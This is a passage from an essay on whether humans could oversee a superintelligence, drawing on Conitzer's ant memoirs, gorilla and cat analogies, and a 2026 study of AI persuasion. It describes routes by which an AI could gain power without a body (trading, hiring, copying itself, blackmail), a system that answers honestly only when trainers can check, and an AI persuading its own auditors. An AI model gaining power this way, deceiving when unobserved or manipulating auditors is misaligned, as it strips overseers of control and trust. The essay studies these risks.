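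A third group of humans is allowed only to give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food and, with less success, how to avoid predators. But they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. Conitzer compares this with proposals for an AI that only answers questions. People would do better than the ants because they can follow advice they don't understand, just as a patient can take a tablet twice a day without knowing what bacteria are.

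An AI that only answers questions is supposed to be safe because people decide what to do with the answers. If they follow advice they can't assess, the system is in effect acting through them, like the prisoner in Vinge's story who gives the slow-thinking masters "helpful advice". One of Conitzer's other memoirs avoids this by letting the humans take only actions that ants would recognise. The humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

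In the final memoir, the ants no longer give instructions. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies them and decides what they would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, and human engineers are now building the spaceship. Time would pass more slowly for these ants, so they would see other colonies develop faster.

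Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what the ants would want here, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council simply gave the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants, whereas alignment researchers usually want AI to follow people's views.

When a vet offers chemotherapy for a dog, the dog can't weigh weeks of sickness against an extra year of life, so its owner watches whether it eats and plays, and then decides. The dog influences the decision through its behaviour, but can't correct an owner who misreads that behaviour. People, however, could correct a superintelligence about anything they could discuss with it, which might include most of what they care about.

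All the memoirs assume that the humans have options the ants could never understand. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be explained, a superintelligence wouldn't need a Council, because it could explain the options and ask. The memoirs therefore show how hard it would be to instruct a system across that kind of gap, but they aren't evidence that people will ever face such a gap.

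### What alignment researchers may have in mind instead

Many talented researchers work on methods that Conitzer thinks would fail, or fall badly short, for a system as far above us as we are above ants. He suggests these researchers may be thinking of other kinds of AI, even when they talk about superintelligence.

Some people may expect AI to end up only somewhat ahead of people. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, given enough effort and help. Like Chalmers, Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is close to the limit. He also suggests that quantum physics may be near the edge of what people can comprehend, since physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. This is weak evidence of such an edge, because physicists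 understand the theory well enough to design lasers and predict the results of experiments. If people understood a superintelligence's plans that well, they could contribute a lot to decisions about them.

Conitzer thinks it more likely that researchers are worried about AI with a few vastly superior abilities. Such a system might suddenly release an organism that killed everyone, even if it understood the world less well than people do in other ways. Or it might imitate people only shallowly but be dangerous because of its speed and scale. A catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence gap like the one between dogs and people, because in these cases people might understand exactly what the system was doing and still be unable to stop it in time.

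Another possibility is an AI that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is. People might want to prevent it from doing so, or ask it to help make the new system safe. It could probably help somewhat, but like us, it wouldn't know how things look to a superintelligence.

Finally, Conitzer suggests that people could have something to teach even a system that exceeded them intellectually in every way. The system might have no experience of its own, and so not know what it's like to be human.

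If researchers mean a system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, Conitzer thinks they will face some of the hardest questions in philosophy. One is whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could be more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But Conitzer points out that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Most people would presumably want a say in that decision, however good the system's moral reasoning was.

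### Gorillas, tigers and cats

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is about power rather than comprehension. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger of creating something more intelligent than one's own species "the gorilla problem". He jokes that gorillas' ancestors did this when they gave rise to people a few million years ago, and that gorillas today would say it was a terrible idea. But those ancestors didn't design people and couldn't influence what people would want.

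In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compares a rabbit with a tiger. When his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, he needed only ointment and a plaster, but a tiger would have killed him. People usually keep pets that are weaker than they are, and Smith thinks AI will soon leave humanity mostly unable to control its own fate. People can keep tigers in zoos, even though tigers are much stronger, because they understand locks. A superintelligence would surpass people in understanding, the ability that lets them keep tigers, which makes the comparison more worrying.

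In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) objects to all such comparisons. He asks which of the animal's properties people are attributing to the software, and how they established that it has them. The gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness, but doesn't show which of a machine's abilities would make people helpless. Brock also complains that speakers move too easily from AI that is better at some task to AI that is generally smarter, and then to AI that pursues a future of its own choosing. He accepts that software can do serious damage without wanting anything.

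Brock's question is a good one, because gorillas are at people's mercy for several reasons. They don't understand what a logging company is, but they also can't organise a defence, control nothing the company depends on, and never had any influence over what people want. Only the first reason is about understanding. People own the power stations and data centres that AI runs on, and they can pass laws about it. A superintelligence would have the kind of power over people that people have over gorillas only if they lost these advantages, and the comparison doesn't explain how that would happen.

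MIRI partly explains how a system could gain power without a body. With an internet connection, it could trade shares, hire people, rent computers and copy itself onto them. Brock asks for this kind of account, which shows how specific abilities could lead to power. This route to power still depends on people and companies continuing to do business with the system, and on nobody shutting it down in time.

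In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Cegłowski argues that intelligence gives less control than people assume. He imagines Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour for years and still be unable to talk it into going in if it didn't want to. An AI on a server would also have to get what it wanted by talking. Even Einstein, who could have picked the cat up, would have needed force rather than intelligence. Cegłowski adds that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s.

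MIRI replies that an AI could hire someone to move a cat. It also argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus beat the soldiers, but they could not invent a better defence before people tried something else.

MIRI's best point is that people are easier to influence than cats. People base their behaviour on abstract ideas and reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text. A cat can't be influenced in these ways because it can't follow an argument. Understanding part of what a more capable mind says can therefore leave a person with less control than understanding none of it.

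### What is different about AI

People choose what an AI learns from and what behaviour its training rewards, whereas dogs had no part in designing people. People can also study an AI in ways that no animal could study us, by stopping it, copying it, and changing one part to compare the results. Researchers found a way to beat a superhuman Go program by playing against a copy of it as often as they liked. Conitzer grants that AI is our own creation and that his comparison with ants is "very much broken" in this respect.

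But training can reward only behaviour that a person or program can assess. A system that always answers honestly would earn the same rewards as one that answers honestly only when its trainers could check, and otherwise says whatever suits its own purposes. Rewards alone therefore couldn't produce the first system rather than the second. A wider intelligence gap would make this worse, because there would be more questions the trainers couldn't check, and the system would be better at recognising them. Researchers might be able to tell the two systems apart by examining their internal activity, but they would have to know what to look for.

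The other major difference is language. A dog's owner can't explain a mortgage in terms the dog would understand. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a superintelligence developed from them would probably know people's concepts very well and could use them to explain its own ideas. Cegłowski suggested that a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That seems less likely for a system trained on what millions of people have written about their thoughts, though such a system would also be better at manipulating people.

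A clear explanation can be dishonest or leave out the main reason. Suppose parents tell their four-year-old that the family is moving because the new house has a garden. The new house does have a garden, but the family is moving because the parents have lost their jobs and can't afford the old house. The child could answer every question about the explanation correctly and still be wrong about why the family is moving.

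People could test an explanation by using it to make predictions. If the garden were the real reason, the parents wouldn't move to a cheaper flat without one. Similarly, people could ask a system to explain a decision, use the explanation to predict what it would do in slightly different cases, and then check. A false explanation would probably soon lead to wrong predictions, unless the system recognised the test and acted to match its explanation. Testing would be much easier for loan decisions, where people can invent thousands of applicants, than for a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

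### Influence in the other direction

Even if people keep the final decision, a system that can change their minds has influence over it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages about it with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes. Others chatted about something unrelated for comparison.

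The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, but AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. On this measure, the debaters' advantage over ordinary people was a bit less than half of AI's.

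The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

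The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and about 12 when it had to write like a human. The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

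In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas in ordinary life people can ignore a message or stop reading.

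The participants could follow the AI's arguments, so these results don't depend on a gap in understanding. The AI's main advantage was how much it could say in a short time, which is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence. People could therefore lose influence to AI long before it has thoughts they can't follow.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals might persuade the people who audit it. They didn't test this, and auditors would have more time than the study's participants and more reason to be suspicious. But a temporary change of mind could be enough, because if an auditor approves a system for release and has doubts a month later, the system is already in use.

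Auditors could limit how much a system writes and how fast, and ask colleagues who haven't talked to it to check each claim separately. The experiments suggest that limits on length and speed would remove much of AI's advantage. But even under those limits, the AI was as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it, and a more capable system might need fewer words to persuade people.
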